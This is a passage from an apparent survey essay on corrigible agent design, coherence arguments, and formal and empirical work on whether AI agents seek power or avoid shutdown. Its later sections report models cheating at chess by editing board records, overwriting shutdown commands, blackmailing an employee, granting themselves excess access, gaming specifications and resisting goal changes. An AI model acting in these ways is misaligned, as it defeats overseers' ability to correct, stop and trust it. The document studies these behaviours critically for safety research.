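Nayebi's agent still maximises utility, but its utility function has five parts. In order of priority, they reward the agent for deferring to a human, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing its task. Nayebi proves that no single reward stream can satisfy all of Soares and colleagues' requirements in every environment where an agent can shut down, tamper with its reward, or benefit from a catastrophe.

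The agent takes a weighted sum of the five parts, with weights far enough apart that success at the task can never make up for a failure to defer. Suppose task scores run from −10 to 10, and the weights are 73 for deference, 50 for the switch, 42 for truth, 41 for reversibility and 1 for the task. The deference score is +1 for waiting and −1 for acting without permission, so waiting gains the agent $2 \times 73 = 146$. The most it could lose by waiting is 84 on truth, 41 on reversibility and 20 on the task, a total of 145, so it always waits.

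This solves the main problem with the off-switch game. An agent that is 99 per cent sure it is right still waits for a human who errs one time in five, because it values waiting for its own sake. Nayebi extends the result to longer tasks and to agents that create other agents, and shows that the chance of failure stays limited if the errors in learning the five parts are small.

Soares and colleagues had already objected to the similar idea of penalizing an agent for deception and for blocking its off switch. They argued that an agent with a reason to deceive people will look for methods that the penalty doesn't cover, and that nobody should build a system that searches for ways to harm them, even if they expect the search to fail. They compared adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

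Nayebi replies that the safety terms always outweigh the task, so the remaining problem is the ordinary machine-learning one of learning those terms accurately. This improves on a penalty of arbitrary size, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because the definitions can still have gaps. For example, his truthfulness term measures only whether each statement is true. The office agent could truthfully tell the manager that a supplier has never delivered late, without mentioning that the firm has used it only once. The proofs also assume an agent that comes close to maximising these five utilities, whereas a trained network may learn to pursue something else. Finally, an agent that waits for permission before every action would have the same delays that, according to Gwern, make tools uncompetitive.

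### Corrigibility as the only goal

Potham and Harms (2025), in *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, go further and remove the separate task goal. Their agent's only aim would be to help a designated person or group, the "principal", to understand, guide and correct it. It would carry out tasks because following instructions is part of being under the principal's control. If the manager told the office agent to increase profits, it would ask over what period and by what methods, and make sure she could change her mind.

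This avoids a tension that Soares and colleagues found between pursuing an ordinary goal and working to remain correctable. It also changes what instrumental convergence implies. The agent would protect itself only to serve its principal, and a shutdown command would immediately override that reason. Potham and Harms suggest that corrigibility might even reinforce itself, because a nearly corrigible agent would want to help its principal find and fix its remaining flaws. They propose to test whether corrigibility survives in models of increasing size, but report no experiments. Self-reinforcement is plausible for an agent whose flaws are small and visible to it. An agent that misunderstood what it means to empower someone might instead become better at acting on that misunderstanding.

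The main objection is that such an agent would serve a bad principal as faithfully as a good one. Potham and Harms's proposed training examples show this. In one, the principal orders a pamphlet denying the Holocaust, and the agent refuses and provides accurate history instead. They label this a failure of corrigibility because the agent is pursuing a goal other than keeping its principal in control. In another, the agent fails by giving unexpired tins to a food bank after the principal told it to throw them away.

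Their answer is to govern the principals, through certification, audits and legal liability, and to add technical limits that block certain harmful actions whoever orders them. If those limits are outside the agent, they work only if nobody asks the agent to remove them. If they are part of its motivation, corrigibility is no longer its only goal, and the designers again have to decide what it should do when its goals conflict.

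## Whether capability brings goals with it

Most designs for corrigible agents assume that a capable agent will have goals that could conflict with correction. Coherence arguments are supposed to justify this assumption. According to these arguments, a capable agent won't throw away money for nothing, so it will look like an expected-utility maximiser, and maximisers pursue goals. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah (2018), in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, accepts most of this but rejects the last step. He agrees that people may well build AI with goals, but argues that we can't infer goals from intelligence alone.

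### A utility function for a twitching robot

Imagine a robot that twitches once a second and does nothing else. Let $h$ be the history of everything it has observed and done so far, and let $a$ be a possible next action. Shah defines

$$U(h,a) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the robot would take action } a \text{ after history } h,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a robot does nothing but twitch, and a utility function assigns one unit to each second it spends twitching. Over 100 seconds, the robot scores 100. If it stopped for one second to catch a falling child, it would score at most 99. The robot therefore maximises this function, and we can write a similar function for any other fixed policy, such as always choosing the action whose name begins with "A".

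The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms don't rule this out. Most of them concern lotteries, and in a world without chance they require little more than transitivity. We can satisfy transitivity by ranking the history the agent chose above all others.

The robot could also be intelligent, with an excellent model of the world that has no effect on its movements. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a thing, but intelligence alone doesn't rule it out. He makes an exception for an AI that contains an explicit utility function and maximises it. Such a function would have to be fairly simple to write down, and he expects simple functions to produce goal-directed behaviour most of the time.

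Losing money can also be rational for an agent whose utility function is over histories. The office agent that paid \$5 for each switch of supplier, and ended up with its original contract, might have wanted that sequence of contracts. *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) gives the example of someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home. The traveller wanted to spend time in Paris, so the airline hasn't swindled them.

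To give the claim content, we have to restrict what utility can depend on. One option is to let it depend only on the state of the world at a given moment, and not on how that state came about. Suppose the office agent starts with supplier A and $m$ dollars, and pays to switch to B, then to C, then back to A. Its choices imply

$$u(A, m) < u(B, m-5) < u(C, m-10) < u(A, m-15).$$

The agent must therefore prefer having supplier A and less money to having supplier A and more money. This is odd but not contradictory, and a utility function can fit it unless we also assume that the agent likes money. Restricting utility functions to states isn't enough by itself, as the twitching robot shows. If every state has the same utility, every policy is optimal, including twitching.

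*Coherence of Caches and Agents* applies a similar restriction to an agent's own estimates of value. If only the state at a deadline $T$ matters, the value of any earlier state is the value of the best state it can lead to:

$$V(s,T) = u(s), \qquad V(s,t) = \max_f V(f(s),\, t+1),$$

where each $f$ is an operation that the agent could perform. An agent that values Thursday's stock at 7, when the best stock it could have by Friday's deadline is worth 5, has made a mistake. It can't reply that it enjoyed Thursday.

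A different approach is to ask whether a utility function usefully describes an agent's behaviour. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* (Fernandez, 2019) compares program lengths to answer this. A program that prints "twitch" over and over is shorter than one that contains a utility function and searches for ways to maximise it, so describing a robot that only twitches as a maximiser just makes the description longer.

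Each of these proposals gives the claim some content, but anyone who uses one has to explain why a capable AI would satisfy it. Shah sees no reason to assume that an AI's utility function covers only states of the world. People care about more than that. For example, a manager might care whether the agent bought or stole the paper on the shelf, even if the shelf looks the same either way.

The restriction also affects how much harm a mistake could do. A slightly wrong utility function need not be catastrophic, though people who worry about maximisers often say it would be. Suppose a function gives each history either 1 or 0, and its designers accidentally give a 1 to a history in which someone needlessly stubs a toe. The harm from that mistake is a sore toe. Shah thinks the real worry is about agents whose goals are slightly wrong, which again assumes that they have goals.

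### Agents that can't rank everything

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley objects to an earlier step, the claim that an agent can avoid needless losses only if its preferences fit a utility function. This doesn't contradict Shah, whose utility function fits only the actions an agent takes. Thornley is discussing the agent's preferences between lotteries, which can include preferential gaps, where the agent prefers neither option and may still prefer neither after one is slightly improved.

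Gaps in an agent's preferences violate completeness, and Thornley finds that the usual theorems assume completeness instead of proving it. Completeness is one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, and their theorem doesn't concern losses. The complete class theorem, on which Yudkowsky relies most, concerns dominated strategies but applies only to agents with complete and transitive preferences. Arguments about bets that guarantee a loss, known as Dutch books, constrain an agent's beliefs, not its preferences. Gustafsson offers a money pump for completeness, but his pumps for the other axioms assume completeness, so they work only if the first one does.

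The pump for completeness would work on the office agent as follows. Contract A provides recycled paper at \$100 a month. A-minus is the same contract at \$105, and contract B provides ordinary paper with same-day delivery. The agent prefers A to A-minus but has a gap between B and each of them. It starts with A, and a salesman offers to swap it for B. The agent has no preference against this, so it might accept. He then offers to swap B for A-minus, and it might accept that too. If it accepts both swaps, it ends up with its old contract at a higher price.

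The agent's preferences don't require it to accept either swap, and Thornley proposes a rule that prevents the loss by forbidding the agent to choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The agent turned down A when it took B, so it must now refuse A-minus and keep B.

The rule never makes the agent act against its preferences if its strict preferences are transitive, it knows in advance which trades are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Such an agent gives up A only if it can still get some option C that isn't worse than A. Forbidden options are all worse than A. If the agent preferred one of them to C, then by transitivity C would also be worse than A, which it isn't.

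The agent does need to remember what it held before. If two agents with these preferences both hold contract B, but only one of them used to hold A, they may respond differently to an offer of A-minus. An agent that doesn't know what trades are coming could still lose money, but Thornley would attribute the loss to its ignorance, not its preferences.

Petersen (2023) proves a more general result in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*. His rule makes the agent compare whole plans and lets it follow any plan it now finds acceptable, unless it strictly preferred another of the currently acceptable plans at an earlier stage. He shows that such an agent never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain, even under uncertainty. Its preferences don't have to be fully transitive, as long as they contain no cycle that includes a strict preference.

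### Whether the gaps would last

An agent that can avoid losses might still have a reason to fill in its gaps. John Wentworth and David Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, give the example of two people, John and David, who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both agree. Their utilities for three of the toppings are:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
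| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they disagree about how anchovy compares with either. Treated as a single agent, they have the same pattern of preferences as the office agent, with pepperoni as A, mushroom as A-minus and anchovy as B. John vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni.

Before the trading begins, they could agree that each will give up his veto with a certain probability. They choose the two probabilities so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, but get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. If the agreement moves 10 percentage points of probability from mushroom to pepperoni, each gains 0.1 units of utility on average.

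Wentworth and Lorell argue that any agent with this pattern of preferences can gain in the same way, and that an agent without it already behaves like a utility maximiser. If so, agents with gaps in their preferences have an incentive to turn themselves into maximisers. Wentworth and Lorell describe the argument as a sketch and point out several problems with it. One is that John and David have to expect the same offers. Another is that they have to plan ahead when they make the agreement but not when they trade. This combination is strange, though it would make sense if a designer chose the agent's preferences in advance.

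The argument is most convincing for a real committee, because each member gains. A single agent with gaps in its preferences might not see the benefit. In any particular sequence of offers, the agreement can change the outcome only by adding or removing anchovy, and the pair has no shared preference about that, so the improvement appears only in the overall probabilities.

Francis and Gustafsson (2025) argue in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* that a rational agent must care about such an improvement, but this is disputed. They hold that an agent should prefer one gamble to another if the first gives it the same chances of outcomes it likes better. The rival principle lets the agent decline to prefer the first gamble if the second is guaranteed not to produce an outcome it likes less than the first would have produced. If Francis and Gustafsson are right, Wentworth and Lorell's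 argument becomes much harder for a single agent to resist.

Petersen, replying partly to Wentworth and Lorell, thinks that gaps in an agent's preferences can last. He imagines a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it sets off towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but it still picked the hay arbitrarily. He also considers agents that face unforeseen choices. He proves that an agent fills in none of its gaps if the new choices involve only familiar options. If they involve new options, it may fill in some gaps, but others remain however many choices it faces.

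A commenter on Petersen's post questions whether this is the right test for safety. An agent might arbitrarily settle on a plan in which nobody presses its stop button, then defend that plan as firmly as if it had preferred it all along. This seems a fair objection to relying on gaps alone. Thornley's shutdown proposal also requires that the agent won't give anything up to change its chances of being shut down, and this condition does not follow from either his rule about options already turned down or Petersen's theorem.

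The philosopher Adam Bales also examined the argument from exploitation in *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2023) and concluded that it fails. Even if we expect advanced AI to avoid exploitation, it doesn't follow that the AI will act as if it were maximising expected utility. He thinks we can still learn something about how to model such systems from the way the argument fails.

### A pressure towards goals

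Grace accepts that coherence doesn't rule out any behaviour, but replies that it could make some behaviours much more likely than others. She also objects to judging coherence from the outside. For example, two couples may be sitting in parked cars, one because they are enjoying their conversation and the other because they can't agree whether to go to the mountains or the sea. Both cars are still, but the second couple will probably settle their disagreement and drive off.

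Grace applies this to an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for \$5 a week. It upgrades to a \$7 membership with morning classes, then accepts a \$1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays \$6 for a worse membership than the original. We could invent a utility function that fits these choices, such as one that rewards agreeing with salespeople. But if the assistant prefers better memberships and lower prices, and weighs them differently each time, it is wasting money by its own standards and has a reason to change. Its developers have a similar reason to fix it, and rivals that waste less may replace it.

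Grace suggests that an agent that becomes more coherent will probably want roughly what it wanted before and get more of it. For example, an agent that treats a red ball as worth anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls will probably settle on a figure such as twelve. It is much less likely to develop a desire for one elaborate sequence of trades. It will get more of what it wants in the same way that two drivers who want to go to different places will cover more ground if they stop taking turns at the wheel. She concludes that the pressure towards coherence is probably also a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour.

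Grace doesn't know how strong this pressure is. Humans still make the inconsistent choices of the Allais paradox after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution, although engineers can change a computer much faster. The pressure may also act only on agents that already have preferences, so her argument explains how an agent's goals might become more effective better than it explains how the agent got them.

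An agent could also stop well short of single-minded maximisation. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from competent non-aligned agents* (2024), written mainly by Grace, counts a system as goal-directed if it systematically makes some states of the world more likely than others. This definition is loose enough to include humans, despite their inconsistencies. The page also gives the example of horses, which have some agency but don't zealously optimise for anything. A horse that did would probably be worth less to its owner. If the same is true of AI, commercial demand will favour agents that get things done but may not favour single-minded maximisers.

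### What a competent agent must know

We can also ask what an agent has to know to succeed, which doesn't require any axioms about preferences. A thermostat needs very little knowledge to heat a room, but if someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will make a cold room colder. An agent that kept succeeding after changes like this would have to keep track of what causes what.

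Levine describes a theorem by Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt that makes this precise. Suppose an agent must choose between two treatments for a disease. The first cures patients with probability $p$, but only if they have a certain gene. The second cures them with probability $q$, but only if they don't. Experimenters vary the share $\alpha$ of patients who have the gene, tell the agent what it is, and see which treatment the agent chooses. An agent that cures as many patients as possible will switch treatments when

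$$\alpha p = (1-\alpha)q.$$

If the agent switches at $\alpha = 0.6$, it acts as though $p$ is two-thirds of $q$. By making many such changes, the experimenters can recover a causal model of everything that affects the agent's success. The model is exact if the agent always responds optimally, and approximate if it nearly does.

This theorem covers single decisions whose results don't depend on a chain of later events. *General agents contain world models* (2025), by Richens, Everitt and colleagues, extends the idea to longer tasks. It assumes an agent that can pursue any of a large family of goals, each made up of several sub-goals. It proves that the probability of each action changing the environment in a given way can be calculated from the agent's policy alone, and gives a procedure for doing so.

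In a simplified example, we ask the office agent to place 100 orders with a supplier, and let it choose whether to aim for at most $k$ orders arriving on time or for more than $k$. If it chooses "more than $k$" when $k$ is 75 and "at most $k$" when $k$ is 85, it is acting as though the supplier delivers about 80 per cent of orders on time. Levine reports that the error in each extracted probability shrinks at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of sub-goals in a sequence, so making the task four times as long halves the upper bound on the error. This holds even for agents that usually fail, though more capable agents yield more accurate models.

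The theorem suggests that it would be hard to build a very general agent that doesn't understand its surroundings. If an agent can complete many long tasks whose success depends on its stop button, its behaviour must reflect what the button does. That is part of what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, and on this evidence it is difficult to separate from general competence. An agent like MuZero, which works only in a world without a stop button, needn't learn about one.

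But a world model doesn't determine an agent's goals, since the same knowledge of suppliers would help it fill the shelves or keep them empty. The theorem starts with an agent that can pursue goals the experimenters supply, so it can't explain why an agent would acquire one of its own. A system could also have a world model without using it to pursue goals. Shah's robot could contain one and keep twitching, and the Scientist AI that Bengio and colleagues propose would use its model only to answer questions.

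The theorem also doesn't establish whether or how an agent represents its model internally. The experimenters can recover the model only because they already know the goal. Levine notes that, without further assumptions, behaviour can't reveal both the model and the goal. An agent that orders ten boxes of paper a week may believe that the office uses ten and want full shelves, or believe that it uses two and want a stockpile.

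### Where the goals would come from

To get from capability to goals, all of these arguments need an extra premise about how the agent became capable, and training can provide one. An agent scored on the results of its work will do badly if it goes round in circles or only twitches, even if that behaviour maximises some utility function over histories. So we have much better reason to expect some concern for outcomes from an agent trained this way than from one we know only to be intelligent. Shah's objection doesn't apply to this inference, which relies on facts about training rather than on a theorem.

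Soares's argument about long tasks also still holds, because an agent can keep recovering from setbacks even if it cannot rank every pair of outcomes. The pressure Grace describes could then make such an agent waste less effort. If the agent is competent at many different tasks, the world-model theorem gives us reason to expect it to know a good deal about its surroundings.

We can't infer from this which outcomes the agent will care about, or for how long. An agent that orders office paper might keep pursuing a delivery despite repeated setbacks, such as a strike or a supplier's bankruptcy, and have no further aims once the paper arrives.

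## Whether having goals leads to seeking power

An agent whose only goal is to get some paper delivered has little use for power, while Omohundro's chess robot could use as much as it could get. To find out which kind of goal is more typical, several researchers have defined power formally and proved that, in certain situations, most possible goals give an agent a reason to gain power or stay switched on.

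### Counting goals at a fork

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. They consider a Markov decision process whose rewards could be anything. For each possible reward function $R$, let $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ be the return that the best policy would earn from state $s$. The discount rate $\gamma$ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps for each step of delay. The power of a state is roughly the average of these returns over a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ of reward functions:

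$$\mathrm{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big].$$

Subtracting $R(s)$ leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front converts the total into an average reward per step, so the result doesn't grow without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

Suppose the office agent comes to a fork. If it goes left, the manager switches it off for good. If it goes right, it keeps running and can settle permanently on supplier A, B or C. Each of these four end states has a random reward between 0 and 1, which the agent collects at every step it spends there. The reward for being off averages 1/2, so that state has a power of 1/2. If the agent goes right, it can pick the best of three rewards, which averages 3/4, so its power there is 3/4.

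We can also count how many goals favour going right. Suppose the agent is so far-sighted that only its end state matters, and assign four different rewards, such as 10, 6, 3 and 1, to the four end states. Of the 24 possible assignments, six give the highest reward to being off and 18 give it to one of the suppliers, so going right is better in three quarters of them. This fraction doesn't depend on the particular numbers, so going right is better with probability 3/4 whenever the rewards are drawn independently from a single distribution and there are no ties.

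Turner and colleagues extend this to larger environments by swapping rewards. If a goal makes being off the best end state, swapping that state's reward with supplier A's makes going right best. When the options on the right include a relabelled copy of the options on the left, every goal that favours left has a counterpart that favours right. They compare this to a vote among all the rearrangements of a reward function, which the side with more options can't lose. In the video game Pac-Man, being caught by a ghost leaves one possible future, while surviving leaves thousands, so most reward functions favour avoiding the ghost, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

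But more power isn't always better for an agent. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one move leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The second move is still best for two-thirds of goals, because the more powerful state is a detour for them.

### Imperfect agents and trained goals

These results assume that the agent follows the best possible policy in a finite world that it can fully observe. They also give equal weight to every rearrangement of the rewards, although designers try to choose good rewards and training shapes the agent's goals.

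Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that the agent doesn't have to be optimal, as long as its decision procedure is "retargetable", meaning that rearranging its settings can change which kind of outcome it chooses. Suppose each setting that leads to shutdown has $n$ rearrangements that lead the agent to stay on, and no two shutdown settings share any of them. Then at least $n$ times as many settings lead to staying on as to shutdown. At the office fork, $n$ is 3. Even a simple program that reads a number from one to six and shuts down only on a one is retargetable, while a program that always shuts down is not.

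A training method can also be retargetable, through changes to its reward function. Turner and Tadepalli discuss Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with treasure spread over many rooms. DQN, an early algorithm, couldn't learn to leave the first room, so changing the value of the treasure wouldn't make it leave. Go-Explore, a later algorithm that explores much better, could probably learn to fetch whichever items earned the most reward. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods are generally more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power. In their view, the agents of 2022 were safe because they couldn't learn the complicated behaviour needed to resist their designers.

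Their discussion of the game also shows that whether most goals favour survival depends on what the goals are about. Suppose the player will die unless it immediately climbs down a ladder, which is one of five possible actions. If rewards depend on where the player ends up, most reward functions favour the ladder, because a living player can reach far more outcomes. But four-fifths of reward functions favour one of the other actions, which lead to death, if rewards depend only on the first action. The prediction that agents will protect themselves therefore applies to agents that care about outcomes, and Shah argued that we can't infer from intelligence alone that an agent does.

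Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, try to take account of training by considering only goals that would have produced the agent's behaviour during training. In the game CoinRun, for example, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so an agent that reached it might have been after either one. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. Krakovna and Kramar imagine an agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or carry on, but can't reach any state it visited in training. Its behaviour in training then doesn't constrain the rewards of the states it can reach, so the swapping argument works again.

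In their version, the agent collects the shutdown reward only once but can return to some other states indefinitely. For shutdown to be the best choice, its reward must be higher than that of any of those states. Swapping the shutdown reward with that of any one of those states produces a goal that fits the training equally well but favours avoiding shutdown. With $n$ such states and a sufficiently patient agent, at least $n$ goals favour avoiding shutdown for every one that favours shutting down, a share of at least $n/(n+1)$. With nine such states, that is at least 90 per cent.

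Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions they would like to see relaxed, including that the agent learns a goal at all, that training picks this goal at random from those that fit, and that the new situation is completely separate from those in training. The random choice is especially hard to accept, because the CoinRun agent learned a simple goal close to what its trainers wanted rather than an arbitrary one that fit its training. Developers can also include shutdown commands in training, which would make such a command less of a new situation.

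### Three strengths of convergence

The philosopher Christian Tarsney wanted a more general result. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, considers an agent that moves through a tree of choices and chance events until it reaches one of a finite number of outcomes. The agent maximises expected utility. Its utility function is random in a weak sense: no outcome is more likely than another to get a high utility, almost any utility function is possible, and the agent isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Suppose this agent must choose between two positions, and that some ranking places one above the other. Tarsney defines three strengths of instrumental convergence:

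- Weak: the agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position as the lower.
- Strict: it is more likely to choose the higher-ranked position.
- Absolute: it chooses the higher-ranked position with probability 1.

The kind of convergence that applies to power depends on what "more power" means. Tarsney represents a position by the set of lotteries an agent could bring about from it. If one position offers everything another does and something extra, convergence is strict. Survival is roughly like this, because an agent that stays on can usually do nothing and get the same result as if it were off. If a position expands the agent's options in every direction, as having more money might, convergence is absolute. The agent can then get a little more of whatever it wants, so it will accept some small risk to reach that position.

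In real choices, gaining one option usually means losing another, so Tarsney also compares positions after relabelling their outcomes, much as Turner and colleagues do. If one position's outcomes include a relabelled copy of another's and something extra, convergence is only weak, but it becomes strict if the larger set extends beyond the copy in every direction.

Many pairs of positions still can't be ranked. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. In a "veto" position, the agent can rule out any one of them, and the other three are equally likely. In a "boost" position, it can raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that likes three outcomes and hates the fourth should choose the veto to rule out the fourth. An agent that wants only one outcome should choose the boost, which gives it a 1/2 chance instead of 1/3. We can't predict the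 choice without knowing which kind of agent is more common. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions avoids this problem.

The prediction becomes much stronger when an agent could gain almost total control. With absolute power it could bring about any outcome for certain, so no other position could be better for it, and near-absolute power would be nearly as good. As with Carlsmith's employee, whether the agent should try still depends on its chance of success and on what it can expect from cooperating. Tarsney concludes that convergence may be of little use in predicting the behavior of agents with rivals of similar strength, for whom seeking power is risky and means giving up other good things.

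### Whether convergence is enough for catastrophe

An agent may find power useful without being willing to do terrible things to get it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, says that arguments for AI catastrophe often run together three claims:

- Power would help agents with a wide range of goals to achieve them.
- A wide range of agents would probably pursue power.
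- They would pursue so much of it that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control.

An agent may not seek power even when power would be useful to it, because it can have other goals too. Money would help Thorstad with many things he wants to do, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Taking over the world is a much bigger step than robbing a bank, and hardly anyone wants to do it.

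The usual informal argument for the catastrophic claim starts from mistakes in training. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, then began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. Thorstad accepts that such mistakes will continue, but many of the examples come from very simple systems, and none involves an agent close to indifferent to the fate of humanity. He expects systems that learn from most of human knowledge to misunderstand their goals less badly. When he asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it said no and gave the right moral reasons. This is weak evidence, because a model that recognises the right answer in conversation may still act differently when working on a task.

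Thorstad makes three objections to the theorems, focusing on Turner and colleagues' version. One is that the theorems are mainly about avoiding shutdown, which isn't the same as taking control of the world. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense, but don't prove it.

Another objection is that the results depend on how we count states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single "off" state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only counts sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there, and so that developers could make agents safe by telling them about it. If we reply that a sensible agent would see little difference between one sheep and another, we can no longer treat the number of states as a guide to behaviour. The same problem affects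 the office fork. If the agent doesn't care which supplier it uses, the three end states on the right count as one, and the share of goals that favour going right falls from three-quarters to a half.

This is a serious objection to the counting theorems, but it weakens Tarsney's argument about survival less. That argument relies on the fact that an agent that stays on can still choose to do nothing, however many states there are. However, it also assumes that the agent gives up no options by staying on, and an agent that has to fight its owners to stay on may lose some by trying.

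Thorstad's remaining objection is that an agent acts on the goals it has, not on rearrangements of them. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping how much he values each act would turn him into a robber, but that doesn't mean he was lucky to avoid becoming one, because his upbringing made such values very unlikely. Training could likewise make such values very unlikely in an AI. This also counts against Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that an AI's goal is drawn at random from those compatible with its training.

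Tarsney and Thorstad both accept that power would be useful for many goals, and both point out that an agent might use it to benefit people. An agent with absolute power in Tarsney's sense could even use it to leave everyone else in charge. Neither thinks convergence alone shows that AI will be catastrophic.

Tarsney and Thorstad disagree about what to assume when nobody has verified an agent's goals. Tarsney assumes we know little about those goals, though he doesn't claim they will be random. He isn't sure that aligning agents will be difficult, but if it is, he thinks developers shouldn't be extremely confident that they have removed a tendency to seek power that most goals would produce. In his view, even a 50 per cent chance that the first superintelligent agent seeks power would be more than enough reason to worry. Thorstad thinks we know more, because training pushes agents towards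 goals that people approve of. He wants anyone who predicts a catastrophe to explain why training would fail so badly that an agent would accept humanity's loss of control in order to achieve its goals. More theorems about random goals are unlikely to settle the dispute, which is about how far from random agents' goals will be.

### Early tests on language models

Researchers have also looked for power-seeking in language models directly. In a 2025 test by Bondarenko and colleagues, models played against a strong chess program and could cheat by altering the record of the board. OpenAI's o3 attempted this in 74 per cent of games and DeepSeek's R1 in 8 per cent. In another test, models received an instruction to shut down while solving a series of maths problems. They sometimes overwrote the shutdown command, even when the researchers had explicitly told them not to. In a third test, a model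 in a fictional company blackmailed an employee after reading about his affair.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute accept the figure for o3 but criticise much of this research. They compare it to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. When a chimpanzee called Washoe first saw a swan and signed "water bird", many people took it as evidence that she could invent phrases. The excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace documented every session with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it.

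Summerfield and colleagues see similar problems in AI research. Striking anecdotes spread without their context. For example, GPT-4 became famous for trying to trick a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots, but a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and had done the browsing. Many studies also lack a control condition, or a theory of what would count as evidence. The chess researchers' definition of cheating included unexpected moves, which could just be bad ones. The blackmail scenario ruled out other ways for the model to reach its goal. Researchers also often describe models as "pretending" or "willing" to do things, when a model may only be playing the part its prompt suggests.

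They attribute the shutdown results to conflicting instructions to solve the problems and to shut down. They suggest checking whether a model also wavers when it is told to recommend one dessert and then learns that another is better. This would be a useful control experiment. It could show that the models have no special attachment to staying on, but an agent that wavers over a stop command is still hard to control. The comparison with role-play has a similar limit, because a model with real tools can have real effects while playing a role, such as sending an email.

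### Tests from 2026

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, ask whether training a model to achieve results makes it more inclined to seek power. They tested 16 versions of the open model OLMo-3-7B-Think, saved at successive stages of training, on the same 76 written tasks, which invite reasoning about actions such as evading shutdown, making copies of oneself and hiding unwanted behaviour. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer contained such reasoning.

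It found the reasoning in 25 per cent of answers after the model had learned to imitate examples, and in 38 per cent after training on preferences between answers. The next stage was reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a computer could check. The rate peaked at 46 per cent early in this stage, then fell to 12 per cent by the end. Between the first version and the last, the model stopped producing the reasoning on 13 tasks and started producing it on three. The paper gives inconsistent p-values for the overall drop, though all are below 0.05. Preliminary results for a larger version of the model also show a fall, from 36 to 22 per cent.

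The early rise is less certain than the final fall. Alparslan and colleagues had a second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, score the same answers. The two judges agreed on only 55 per cent of them at the peak, about what chance would produce. They agreed on 88 per cent at the end, but a judge that never found anything would have agreed just as often. The fall is also modest evidence against instrumental convergence, because resources and survival are of little use to a model learning to solve maths problems, and this kind of training may give it no reason to value them.

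The *SysAdmin* benchmark measures models' actions as well as their words. It puts a model in charge of a simulated Linux computer and gives it ten jobs in a row, with up to 25 turns for each. A job might be to create an account that can only read log files. A model that also gave itself unrestricted access to the machine would be seeking power, because the job didn't require it. The researchers varied whether the model faced termination for failing too many tests, and whether it had been warned that someone would review its work for shortcuts. Seven leading models attempted 2,800 tasks in total. AI judges assessed the models for power-seeking, and the researchers used human ratings to correct the judges' errors. The corrected estimates of power-seeking ranged from 0 to about 5 per cent per model. When the researchers explicitly prompted models to seek power, the judges detected it every time.

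This design addresses several of Summerfield and colleagues' complaints, since it reports rates and compares conditions. But each model attempted only about 400 tasks. A model that sought power once in a thousand tasks would have about a two-in-three chance of never doing so in 400, yet would do so thousands of times over millions of tasks. The explicit prompts also show only that the judges can spot blatant cases.

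The researchers found power-seeking to be a less pronounced problem than either specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the letter of a task but not its purpose, or resistance to changes in the model's goals. They do not count this resistance as power-seeking, so the low headline figure leaves out one of the behaviours that Omohundro and Bostrom most clearly predicted.

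## Whether goal-directedness can be measured apart from capability

A model that rarely seeks power in tests may have no goal that power would help it achieve, or it may have such a goal but not be capable enough to pursue it. Making the model more capable is much riskier in the second case. To tell the two cases apart, researchers need a measure of goal-directedness that doesn't simply rise and fall with capability.

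### Goals as predictions

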